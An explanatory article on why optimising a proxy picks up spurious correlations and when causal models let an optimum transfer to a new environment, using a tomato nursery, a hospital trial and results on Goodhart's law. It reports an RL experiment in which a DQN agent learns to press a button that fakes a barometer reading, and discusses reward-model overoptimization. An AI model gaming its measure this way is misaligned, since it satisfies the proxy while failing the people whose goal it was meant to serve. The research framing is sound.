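# Why optimising a proxy picks up spurious correlations, and when causal structure keeps an optimum valid in a new environment

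## Proxies, environments and causal graphs

People choosing among many options often cannot score them on the outcome they care about. Survival takes years to observe, a harvest takes a season, and no instrument measures whether an answer to a question is good. So they score something quicker or cheaper to measure that tends to go along with the outcome, such as a blood test, the look of a plant or a reader's rating. The outcome they want is the *true objective*, and the measured or fitted quantity they optimise in its place is the *proxy*. Optimising the proxy works as long as high scores and good outcomes keep occurring together. Researchers in statistics, economics and machine learning have studied when they stop doing so.

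In economics, one version of this problem is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the causal kind, a proxy can correlate with the true objective without influencing it, so raising the proxy may not raise the objective. Researchers analyse such cases with causal models, which predict how a system would behave if someone changed part of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, the field began in the 1920s, chiefly with the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright.

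### A nursery and its graph

A nursery grows tomato plants in many beds. It wants plants that yield a lot of fruit, but the fruit comes months later, so the staff judge each plant by how green its leaves are. Green leaves usually mean good soil, and plants in good soil usually yield well. Yield is the true objective, and greenness is the proxy.

An *environment* is a setting that determines how such variables arise and how often each value occurs. The nursery's home beds, where the staff score plants and learn what a green leaf indicates about yield, are the *evaluation environment*. The *target environment* is a hill where the nursery has also bought land and plans to use the plants or rules of thumb it chooses at home. There is a *distribution shift* between the two environments if combinations of soil, water, greenness and yield occur with different frequencies, meaning that the joint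 distribution differs.

A causal graph for the nursery has four variables and three arrows. Soil affects greenness, soil affects yield, and water affects yield. No arrow runs from greenness to yield. Chlorophyll does feed the plant, but we assume these plants differ too little in colour for that to affect yield.

A *causal parent* of a variable affects it directly, and the graph shows this as an arrow from the parent to the variable. Yield has two causal parents, soil and water, and greenness has one, soil. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Soil is a confounder of greenness and yield. Their correlation is therefore a *spurious correlation*, an association with the outcome that does not come from an effect on the outcome and may change between environments.

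The graph also gives a way to take the joint distribution apart. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write it as a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's causal parents. For the nursery:

P(soil, water, greenness, yield) = P(soil) · P(water) · P(greenness | soil) · P(yield | soil, water)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor describes a mechanism, which is the rule linking a variable to its causal parents. An *invariant mechanism* is one that is the same in every environment considered. If tomatoes on the hill respond to soil and water just as they do at home, then P(yield | soil, water) is invariant. Whether they do is an empirical question that drawing a causal graph does not settle.

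Confounding is only one source of spurious correlation. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add two more. First, the outcome may cause the feature. A heavy crop of tomatoes bends the stems, so bent stems correlate with high yield, but bending stems doesn't increase yield. Second, the correlation may come from how the data were selected. If the nursery keeps records only of plants that were either very green or very productive, every pale plant in the records is productive, so pale leaves appear to predict high yield.

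The meaning of "spurious" varies. In statistics, any correlation that is not causal is spurious, including a coincidence. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that very few of the machine-learning papers they reviewed relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or did harm. A non-causal correlation can also be reliable, which is why the definition above has "may change" rather than "will change". For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so each helps predict the other, although changing the tides would not change the brightness of the night.

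### Seeing green leaves and dyeing them

If the staff pick out the greenest plants, they mostly pick plants in good soil, and those plants mostly yield well. The relevant quantity for picking plants is P(yield | greenness), the distribution of yield among plants that happen to have a given colour.

Now suppose someone sprays every plant with green dye to the same deep shade. The leaves match those of the best plants, but the soil and the yield don't change. Spraying is an *intervention*, written do(X = x), which sets a variable from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. The distribution of yield under this intervention is written P(yield | do(greenness)).

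Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe intervening on a variable as replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other variable's equation unchanged. In the nursery example, dyeing removes the factor P(greenness | soil) from the product and leaves the other factors as they were. Colour then carries no information about soil, and P(yield | do(greenness)) is the distribution of yields over the whole nursery, whatever the shade of the dye.

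Digging compost into the beds is also an intervention, this time on soil, and its effect runs along both of soil's arrows, making the leaves greener and the crop heavier. Plants given good soil do as well as plants found in it, because nothing in this graph confounds soil with yield. Setting greenness directly has no effect on yield, even though observed greenness predicts it.

Observational data alone cannot show which causal graph is right. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example that European countries with more storks have higher birth rates. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and all three graphs fit the data on storks and births equally well. A nursery that recorded only greenness and yield would have the same problem.

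The staff can check the nursery's graph by testing the soil. If the graph is correct, greener plants should yield no more than paler ones in equally good soil. But a graph in which greenness affects soil, rather than the reverse, would imply the same pattern. Ruling out that graph requires knowing how plants work or trying the dye.

### Changes of environment as interventions

The same framework covers changes caused by weather, suppliers or a move to a new site, as well as those made by staff. A *hard* intervention, such as dyeing, fixes a variable at a value. A *soft* intervention changes the rule that generates the variable but lets it keep varying. A distribution shift can then be written as replacing one or more factors in the product.

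The hill may have poorer soil, in which case P(soil) changes and the other factors stay the same. If the hill is drier, P(water) changes and the crop suffers, but greener plants are still likely to yield more. If the hill's supplier polishes the leaves with a wax that darkens them, P(greenness | soil) changes, and greenness becomes a poor proxy even though yields stay the same. The worst case for the nursery would be a hill that suits only another variety of tomato, with its own response to water, because that would change P(yield | soil, water), the rule the nursery most hoped to carry over.

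Pearl and Bareinboim represent such differences in a causal graph by drawing an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between two populations. Leaving out the extra arrow assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. The position of the arrow can change the prediction. Suppose the leaves on the hill are paler on average. The cause could be poor soil, or strong sun that bleaches leaves even in good soil. The staff should expect a smaller crop if the cause is soil and a normal one if it is sun, but the leaf records may look identical in both cases if nobody has tested the soil. In Pearl and Bareinboim's own example, the residents of two cities differ in language skill, which stands in for their unrecorded age.

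Factoring a joint distribution into causes and their effects can confine a change to one factor. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes differ between the countries, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way, so P(altitude) changes and P(temperature | altitude) hardly does. In the reverse factorisation, P(temperature) · P(altitude | temperature), both factors change. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) covers the same two-variable case, as well as interventions on the effect, where the cause keeps its old distribution and the effect takes on a new one that is independent of the cause.

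Schölkopf and colleagues generalise from such cases to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in distribution usually affect only a few of the causal factors. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds this hypothesis into a statistical prior, under which any given mechanism has a small expected chance of changing in a new domain. The prior assumes that real changes are sparse but adds no evidence that they are.

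Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over a fixed set of variables. Calling a shift an intervention is therefore almost uninformative unless one can add that most mechanisms stayed the same. If every mechanism may differ between two populations, which a causal graph can show with an extra arrow into every variable, Pearl and Bareinboim note that nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

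Sample selection is one shift that fits the description badly. The nursery in the earlier example records only plants that are very green or very productive. If the hill's manager records every plant, the two sets of records will show different relationships between pale leaves and yield, even though soil, water and tomatoes behave identically in both places. To represent the difference, the graph needs another variable for whether a plant was recorded, with arrows into it from greenness and yield. In the home data, that variable is always "yes". A mixture of interventions that set every variable at once could reproduce the numbers, but it would lose the fact that the mechanisms are the same. Pearl and Bareinboim set this problem aside as man-made, to keep it separate from differences in the populations themselves.

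The new environment may also contain variables that the home graph lacks, such as a blight on the hill that the home beds never had. Richens and Everitt say that interventions do not naturally represent some shifts, including selection bias and changes in the set of variables. Pearl and Bareinboim can handle some structural changes by starting from the target's graph instead, but they leave out cases where the direction of cause and effect differs between the two places.

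### Predicting, selecting and setting

The nursery can use greenness in three ways, each with different risks. The first is to *predict* a plant's crop from its greenness without changing the plant. Any correlation that holds in the current environment is enough for this, even a spurious one.

An optimiser can *select* among existing plants, keeping those above some threshold of greenness and discarding the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a cut-off on the proxy, which narrows the set of permitted states without changing how any state came about. The remaining plants do tend to stand in good soil, because selection doesn't break the link between soil and greenness. Selection can still fail in other ways.

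It can also *set* variables to new values. Dyeing the leaves raises the score without changing the goal, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. If the nursery instead gives every bed the same excellent compost, the crop improves, but greenness no longer indicates which plants will do best, because the soil differences it used to reveal are gone.

In practice a search can shift from selecting to setting. This can happen when the growers may treat their plants however they like before submitting them, and the staff choose the greenest. The staff are still only choosing, but some of the plants have been sprayed green, and the more extreme the greenness the staff look for, the more likely they are to choose one of those.

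Formulas for prediction mostly come from *ordinary training*, which machine-learning researchers call empirical risk minimisation. It fits a model to minimise average error on pooled data, using every available feature. Nothing in this procedure favours soil over leaf colour, so if the soil tests are crude and leaf colour helps fill in what they miss, the fitted formula will use leaf colour. Bell and Wang add that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

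The usual measure of a choice is its *regret*, the expected value of the best available choice minus that of the choice made. Regret can be zero even when the result is poor, as when drought on the hill halves every crop but the staff still picked the plant with the highest expected value.

A choice or model is *worst-case optimal* if it has the lowest possible maximum error or regret over a stated set of environments. For example, a rule based on leaf colour might beat one based on crude soil tests in the home beds but do much worse wherever somebody waxes the leaves. The soil rule then has the better worst case over a set that includes environments with waxed leaves, though the leaf rule may well do better if the set excludes them.

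## Theory: how maximising a proxy selects non-causal features

A search for high-yielding tomatoes can end up selecting for green leaves in three steps. The fitted model gives weight to greenness because greenness predicts yield. Searching for the highest predicted yield then increases greenness. Finally, either that increase or a new environment breaks the correlation that the weight depended on. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) describes the same process for rules that score people, such as insurance prices. A regression that omits a hidden cause gives weight to visible features correlated with it, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. People then change the visible features without changing the hidden cause, and the rule no longer predicts the outcome.

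### Fitting: why greenness gets a weight

Suppose the nursery's staff record water and greenness for every plant but never test the soil. Write U for soil quality, C for water, S for greenness and Y for yield, each measured from the nursery's average, so that an ordinary plant scores zero on everything. In the home beds:

S = U + leaf noise

Y = C + U + error

Soil, water and leaf noise are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Their variances, meaning their average squared distances from the mean, are 1, 1 and 0.25. The error in yield averages zero and is independent of them.

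Least squares, a common form of ordinary training, chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. It gives water a weight of 1, which is water's real effect. The covariance of greenness and yield, which comes entirely from soil, is 1, and the variance of greenness is 1.25, so greenness gets a weight of 1/1.25:

predicted Y = C + 0.8S

A causal predictor that had only these records would use water and ignore greenness. Its error from soil would then be the whole variance of soil, which is 1. Using greenness reduces that error to 0.2, because greenness reveals most of what the staff don't know about soil. Training therefore penalises the causal predictor, and collecting more plants from the same beds only brings the learned weight on greenness closer to 0.8, which is the right weight for predicting yields in those beds.

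### Search: what the formula asks for

Now the staff use the formula to design a plant. Extreme values cost more than moderate ones, so the staff set the limit c² + s² ≤ 25, where c and s are the chosen levels of water and greenness. Within that limit, c + 0.8s is highest at c = 3.90 and s = 3.12, where the predicted yield is 6.40.

The search changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and greenness got its weight because it helps with prediction, not because it makes tomatoes grow. Much the same happens when the people being scored change the features themselves. In Shavit and colleagues' model, they choose how much effort to make, with a penalty that rises with the square of that effort. If each feature can be changed separately and is equally hard to change, they also change each one in proportion to its weight.

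What the nursery harvests depends on how the plant came to have those values:

| How the plant gets its water and greenness | Average yield |
|---|---|
| It has c = 3.90 and s = 3.12 naturally, in the home beds | 6.40 |
| The staff water it to 3.90 and dye its leaves to 3.12 | 3.90 |
| The same, with a dye that costs 0.5 of yield per unit | 2.34 |
| It has both values naturally, in a place where S = −U + noise | 1.41 |
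| The staff spend the whole budget on water (c = 5, s = 0) | 5.00 |

The formula's prediction is correct in the first row. Home plants with a greenness of 3.12 have soil worth 2.50 on average, and adding the 3.90 from water gives 6.40. But only about one in eight million home plants would be at least that well watered and that green, so a search that must produce an actual plant will have to make one.

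Dye does not change the soil, which stays at its average of zero, so only the water affects the outcome. A harmful dye lowers the outcome by a further 1.56. Similarly, drugs that suppress a warning sign without treating the disease can fail to help, and can also do harm.

In the fourth row, nobody dyes the plants. Greenness there goes with poor soil, perhaps because a mineral in the thin earth darkens the leaves, and a plant that green stands in soil worth −2.50. Dyed plants would do better there than naturally green ones, because greenness from dye is not a sign of poor soil.

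Spending everything on water gives 5.00, as the formula predicts. This is 1.40 less than the formula predicts for its top-ranked plan. But if dye is the only way to get greenness, the all-water plan actually gives 1.10 more than the top-ranked plan, so the regret of following the formula is 1.10.

The table leaves out the case where the staff reach the same greenness by adding compost. The soil itself then rises by 3.12 and the yield comes to about 7.0, more than the formula predicted, because some of a naturally green plant's greenness is leaf noise, while the greenness added by compost comes entirely from the soil. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response to a rule *gaming* if it changes the prediction but not the outcome, and *improvement* if it changes both. It gives an example in which a rule that uses only a non-causal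 feature still produces improvement, because raising the feature together with a cause is easier than raising it alone. So a non-causal feature in the formula does not by itself make the search fail, since the result also depends on the price of dye relative to compost.

### Why a stronger search widens the gap

Let r be the square root of the budget, so r = 5 above. The formula predicts 1.28r, but a dyed plant yields 0.78r, so the shortfall is 0.50r. At r = 5 the shortfall is 2.50. At r = 10 the formula predicts 12.81, the staff harvest 7.81, and the shortfall is 5.00. The regret relative to spending everything on water is 0.22r, so it also grows in proportion to r.

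The harvest still grows in this example because part of every larger budget goes to water. A harder search would reduce the harvest only if each unit of dye lowered the yield by more than 1.25. In a linear model like this one, "worse" therefore means a wider gap between predicted and actual results and a larger regret, but not necessarily a smaller harvest.

Dyeing also makes the formula less accurate. Suppose the staff dye a plant to 3.12 whatever its soil. The squared error from soil is then 1 + (0.8 × 3.12)², or about 7.2, and it grows without limit as the dye gets deeper. The water-only predictor's error stays at 1. If only some plants are dyed, the full formula remains the better predictor on average until about one plant in nine is dyed.

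Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, prove a general version for yes-or-no outcomes. Their graph has the same shape as the nursery's. In their example, a bank predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education is only correlated with repayment because social background affects both. Applicants who would be refused change their features with as little effort as possible to get approved. The loss after this response stays under a fixed limit for the best classifier that uses only causal features, but it has no such limit for the best classifier that uses all features, because applicants can change how education relates to background.

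In exchange, the causal classifier gives up any information the spurious feature carries about the hidden cause. Some of that information may survive the push, so the theorem guarantees an upper bound on the loss but does not show that the causal classifier always does better. In simulations, Góis and colleagues searched for the linear rule that made the fewest errors once applicants had responded. As the applicants' budgets grew, the best rule put less weight on the spurious feature, and eventually none. A rule that used both features and was tuned to small budgets did badly when budgets were larger.

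### Pressing the barometer

A learning algorithm can find the equivalent of dye on its own. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a simulated dog in Scotland must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. Air pressure determines the coming weather with 90% reliability, and a barometer in the house shows the pressure with 90% reliability. The barometer also has a button that sets its reading to high. The dog earns 8 points for going out in the sun without a coat and 4 for going out in the rain with one. It loses 8 for either mismatch and 1 for each period spent indoors.

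Ashton trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. Both learn by trial and error from the points they receive. With the pressure hidden, A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a real high reading, and averaged 4.15 points. DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and averaged 2.05 points. When Ashton let DQN observe the pressure itself, it found the best strategy every time.

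The points in this problem measured exactly what the dog was meant to achieve. The proxy arose during learning, as the dog came to attach a high value to high readings. Ashton tentatively suggests that DQN averages real high readings with faked ones because it learns from a store of past experience that does not record whether someone had pressed the button earlier. This remains a hypothesis, since the experiment did not vary the store separately. But A2C's success shows that an agent can sometimes learn the difference between seeing a high reading and setting one by trial and error, without being given a causal graph.

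### Goodhart's four kinds

The four kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The nursery can suffer all of them.

*Regressional* failure needs only noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, choosing the highest scores also favours cases where the noise happened to be high. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height. The players will be good, but not as good as their height suggests. Similarly, staff who treated greenness as an exact measure of soil would expect 3.12 from our plant and get 2.50. The weight of 0.8 already corrects for this. It gives a Bayes estimate, which shrinks a noisy reading towards typical values by the right amount, so the first row of the table is accurate even though the staff picked the plant for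 its high score. The noise remains, though, so the staff will still miss some better plants with paler leaves.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. A simplified model may fit well in the observed range but badly outside it, as a straight line fits only a short piece of a curve. Or a different process may apply beyond some boundary, as when the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

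Dyeing the leaves is an example of *causal* failure, which can happen even when the optimiser understood the original correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that building enough windmills on a windy site can slow the wind that made the site attractive.

*Adversarial* failure involves someone with different aims, such as the growers who spray their plants before submitting them. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story, perhaps a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

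Fitting the formula is not a failure of any of these kinds. Selecting for greenness exposes the nursery to regressional and extremal failures, and dyeing exposes it to causal failure. If the growers do the dyeing, the failure is also adversarial, though the mechanism is the same.

The place where greenness goes with poor soil fits none of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect. They define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship to collapse, but in that place the relationship had reversed before the search began. The search made the shortfall larger. A plant one unit greener than average falls 1.6 short of its prediction there, while the plant that the formula picks falls 5.00 short.

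Writers disagree about how separate the kinds of Goodhart effect are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart, with answer length in reward models as its example. That works if the optimiser only selects, because a confounded proxy then behaves like a noisy one. It works less well if the optimiser sets variables, because the Bayes estimate itself is then wrong. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart tends to appear first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial. This order can only be rough, because even the first drop of dye produces a predicted gain that doesn't occur.

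### Rare large errors

A proxy can also fail without a confounder. Suppose the staff weigh the crop instead of looking at leaves. True yields follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The scale is exact, except that each weighing has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reading 10 units too high. This error is independent of the soil, the water and the plant.

If the staff keep plants with readings above 2, the average true yield of those plants is 2.27. With a cut-off of 3, it drops to 1.89 because faulty readings now make up a large share of those that pass. At 4 it is 0.13, and at 5 it is practically zero, the same as for plants picked at random, since nearly every plant that passes does so because of the fault.

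In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + error, where G is the goal. They keep only the options whose M exceeds a cut-off and examine how G changes as the cut-off rises. If the error is independent of the goal, the result depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as its size increases, which is called the tail of the error's distribution.

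Normal errors have thin tails and do little damage if the goal G is also normal. The correlation between M and G among the selected options falls to zero extremely slowly, and G keeps rising.

Exponential errors are a borderline case. When such an error exceeds a given level, the average excess is the same whatever the level. If the goal lies between 0 and 1, its average therefore rises and then stays flat as the cut-off increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the *weak* Goodhart's law, where more optimisation is useless.

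Power-law errors have thick tails, so the average amount by which errors above a given level exceed it grows in proportion to that level. An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach a high cut-off than one with a high goal value, so it also tends to overshoot the cut-off by more. Among the selected options, those with the lowest goal values therefore have the highest average scores. As the cut-off rises, the average goal value of the selected options rises at first, then falls back to what it would have been with no selection. This is the *strong* Goodhart's law, where more optimisation does harm.

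Even a very high correlation between measure and goal gives limited protection. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for thick-tailed errors, if the correlation is 0.99, it is unsafe to select more strictly than the top 14%. The rule fits best when the goal is bounded. If the goal also follows a power law, selection can be much stricter before it becomes unsafe. If the goal's tail is thicker than the error's, even the strictest selection stays safe, because the highest scores then come mostly from very good options.

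*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results without assuming exact distributions. As selection gets stronger, the average goal value among selected options returns to its unselected mean if the error is independent of the goal and the error's tail is thick enough compared with the goal's. The average instead grows without limit if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal value is unbounded above.

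These results all assume that the error is independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case without independence, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its thickest tail where the goal is most negative. Selecting on the measure then drives the goal towards minus infinity.

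They also simulate a recommender system whose user drifts towards liking whatever the system has shown. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence changes the rate at which the goal improves but not the direction. They call this *benign*. In their thick-tailed example, large errors go with small values of the goal, and selection pushes the goal down to its minimum. They also redefine the older labels, so "strong" now requires the goal to approach its minimum, and the same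 case can carry different names:

| Goal and error | Average goal as the cut-off rises | Label in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Label under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Rises, then stays flat | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then falls to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
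| Exponential goal, power-law error that is larger when the goal is small | Falls to its minimum | Not treated | Strong |

Greenness in the nursery is a benign proxy as long as the staff only select plants. Soil confounds greenness and yield, but all the variables are normally distributed, so picking ever greener home plants gives ever better crops. The faulty scale makes selection useless even though there is no confounder. Confounding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a proxy to fail under selection.

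Maximising a proxy can do harm even without error or uncertainty. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines proxies that omit something valuable which competes for the same resources. In one example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, the proxy is happiness alone, and resources limit the two together. Maximising the proxy gives happiness of about 4.25 and beauty of zero, which is a loss for anyone who started with 3 of each and a small gain for anyone who started with 2 of each. Neth uses such cases to correct an earlier model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose condition for harm did not guarantee that things would end up worse than they began. Neth's condition requires that some neglected feature already matters enough that driving it to its minimum would leave things worse than they are now. The nursery also loses something in this way, because budget spent on dye can't be spent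 on water.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The results on tails support the first claim, because the turning point depends on the largest errors, which are also the rarest, so ordinary data contain little information about them. They also suggest that strong Goodhart failure is the plausible default. This is less secure, because the same theorems give harmless outcomes for thin-tailed errors, and whether a given proxy has thin-tailed errors is an empirical question. Neth considers a simpler safeguard, which is to keep optimising until the true objective starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires some measure of the true objective during optimisation,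 which a nursery can get by weighing a few crops but a drug developer may not get for years.

### Confounding and errors outside the data's range

Besides the dye, the designed plant's water level is a problem. At 3.90, it is far above what most home plants receive, yet in the formula every extra unit of water helps equally. If roots instead began to drown at 3, and each further unit of water reduced yield by one unit, the fitted weight would hardly change, because only about one home plant in 740 gets more than 3.

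The dyed plant then yields 2.10 instead of 3.90, and the plan that put the whole budget on water yields only 1.00. Restricting the formula to causal parents protects the nursery only from dye. Here it even shifts more of the budget into the region where the formula is wrong about a real cause.

The two errors have different remedies. More records from very wet beds would reveal the drowning, and so would a more flexible curve fitted to them. *Embedded Agency* describes another precaution, quantilisation, which means choosing at random from the top fraction of a trusted range of options instead of taking the best one. If the formula overestimates yields in the trusted range by 0.02 on average, a random pick from the top tenth overestimates by at most 0.2 on average. Knowing how the errors are distributed also helps with the faulty scale. Staff who know about the fault can treat a reading of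 11 as probably a 1, and choose by expected yield instead of the dial reading.

None of this prevents the loss from dyeing plants. The weight of 0.8 is already the correct estimate for undyed plants, and adding greener home plants to the records would confirm it. A tighter budget shrinks the loss but doesn't remove it, because even one unit of dye on an ordinary plant has a predicted gain of 0.8 and a real gain of zero.

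That also makes the confounding easy to detect. The staff can dye a few ordinary plants by one unit and wait for the harvest. The same small trial with water would show the predicted gain of one unit, but it would not show what happens above 3.

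## Theory: when a causal model keeps an optimum valid elsewhere

Suppose the nursery's trials have shown the staff that water raises yields and dye does not. They spend the whole budget on water, which is the best plan for the home beds. It may not be the best plan for the hill, and "causal knowledge transfers" could mean three things. It could mean that the same plan is still best on the hill. It could mean that the best plan varies with conditions, but the rule for picking it from what the staff can observe stays the same. Or it could mean that the staff have to choose again, but can work out the new best plan from the old model and a few facts about the hill. These claims need different assumptions, which are easier to see in a medical example.

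### The action, the rule and the recalculation

A hospital runs a randomised trial of two treatments. Treatment A cures 90% of young patients and 30% of old ones, and treatment B cures 60% of both groups. In the hospital's city, 70% of patients are young, while in a second city only 30% are. We assume that each treatment's cure rate for each age group is the same in both cities.

| Choice | Cured where 70% are young | Cured where 30% are young |
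|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 72% | 48% |
| B for everyone | 60% | 60% |
| A for the young, B for the old | 81% | 69% |

The 72% is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%, and the 48% is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30%. If everyone must get the same treatment, A is best in the first city and B in the second. A health service that carried A over to the second city would have a regret of 12 percentage points, although the mechanism linking age and treatment to recovery is the same in both. An invariant outcome mechanism is therefore not enough to keep an action optimal.

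The action does stay best if the shift is small enough, which here means that more than half the patients are young. It also stays best under any age mix if it is the better treatment for every age group, as A would be if B cured only 25%. In the nursery, the effects of soil and water add up, so poorer soil on the hill lowers the yield of every watering plan by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If water helped only plants in good soil, the ranking could change. If the two cities differed only in how often doctors had prescribed A before the trial, the trial's result would apply unchanged in the second city, because randomisation removes the influence of doctors' habits.

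The rule in the last row is best in both cities, and the health service can adopt it without knowing the second city's age mix. However, the health service needs to record age and have a trial that gave both treatments to both age groups. If no old patient had received B, the data would not show B's effect on old patients. This requirement, called *overlap*, is that the evaluation environment must contain the combinations of patient and treatment that matter in the target environment.

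The rule also depends on age capturing whatever makes the treatments work better for some patients than for others. Suppose the real cause is a gene that nobody has recorded. A cures every carrier and 20% of other patients, and in the first city seven-eighths of the young and one-eighth of the old are carriers. That produces exactly the cure rates of 90% and 30%. If only a quarter of the young in the second city are carriers, A cures 40% of the young there, and the rule gives them the worse treatment. The relationship between age and recovery has changed, even though the mechanism linking gene and treatment to recovery is the same.

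### The transport formula

Moving from 72% to 48% required the age-specific results of the trial and the age mix of the second city. Pearl and Bareinboim call the general problem *transportability*, meaning whether one can infer a causal effect in a target population from experiments elsewhere and observations in the target. The simplest case has this formula, in which stars mark the target population:

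P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome, and z a set of characteristics such as age. The formula takes the treatment's effect at each value of z from the trial and weights it by how common that value is in the target. It requires no trial in the target and no records of who recovered there.

Pearl and Bareinboim prove that the formula holds if the treatment does not affect z and z accounts for every difference between the populations that could alter the effect. One can check the second condition on a graph that marks the differences with extra arrows. To do so, one deletes the arrows into the treatment and sees whether holding the treatment and z fixed blocks every path from the extra arrows to the outcome. If it does, z is *S-admissible*, and the effect at each value of z is the same in both populations. The formula also requires overlap, meaning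 that the trial included every value of z that occurs in the target.

If an extra arrow points directly at the outcome, no choice of z can block it. We then can't use the trial to draw conclusions about the target, but the target's own records may be enough if nothing there confounds treatment and outcome.

The condition on z rules out convenient substitutes for a cause. Suppose the hospital never recorded age, only whether patients use its phone app. In the first city all the young use it and none of the old do, so app users respond to A like young patients. In the second city, where 30% of patients are young, all the young and more than half of the old use the app, which makes 70% of patients app users. The formula with app use as z then gives A a cure rate of 72%, when the true figure is 48%. The share of app users is the same in both cities, so the shift isn't visible in the records.

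The formula also fails if the treatment affects z. Suppose A works partly by lowering a blood marker. In the trial, A lowers the marker in 80% of patients. Of these patients, 80% recover, compared with 40% of the others, so 72% recover overall. In another city, A lowers the marker in only half the people who take it, so the right prediction is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The weights must describe people who take A, so P*(z | x) must replace P*(z). If only a tenth of the general population there has a low marker, the original formula would give 44%. Pearl and Bareinboim derive the corrected formula for substitute endpoints in drug trials. It assumes that nothing confounds taking A with the marker, and that the populations differ only in how the marker responds.

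One cannot choose between these formulas by inspecting the data, because different causal graphs can fit the same records and call for different weights. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that identifying where two populations may differ takes more knowledge than drawing the causal graph of each. Their conditions also have to work however the variables interact. Assuming that effects add up, as in the nursery, makes it possible to transfer more results.

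### The worst case for prediction

A forecaster who can't recalculate because they don't know what shifted may want a predictor whose error stays limited whatever the shift is. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a theorem about such predictors.

The features divide into C, for which P(Y | C) is the same in every environment under consideration, and N, the rest. The predictor g(C) is the average outcome given C. The theorem is that no continuous predictor, whichever features it uses, has a lower maximum squared error than g over all environments that share this P(Y | C), however N behaves in them.

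For any predictor f that uses both C and N, and any environment in the set, the proof constructs a second environment in which f's error is at least as large as g's error in the first. The second environment keeps the joint distribution of C and Y but draws N at random, independently of both. It also belongs to the set, because P(Y | C) has not changed. N now carries no information about Y, and for each value of N, f is a function of C. No function of C has a lower average squared error than g, so f does at least as badly as g in the second environment. Because g uses only C, its error is the same in both environments. Therefore, f's maximum error over the set cannot be below g's.

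In the nursery, C is water and N is greenness. In the proof's environment, somebody dyes each plant a random shade, with the same spread as natural leaves. The fitted formula's error, excluding the noise in yield itself, then rises from 0.2 to 1.8, while the error of predicting from water alone stays at 1.

The causal predictor's error is the same in every environment only if we also assume that the outcome equals a function of C plus noise that does not depend on C and has the same distribution everywhere. If yields vary more in wet beds than in dry ones, moving to a wetter hill raises the error even though g remains the best predictor based on water.

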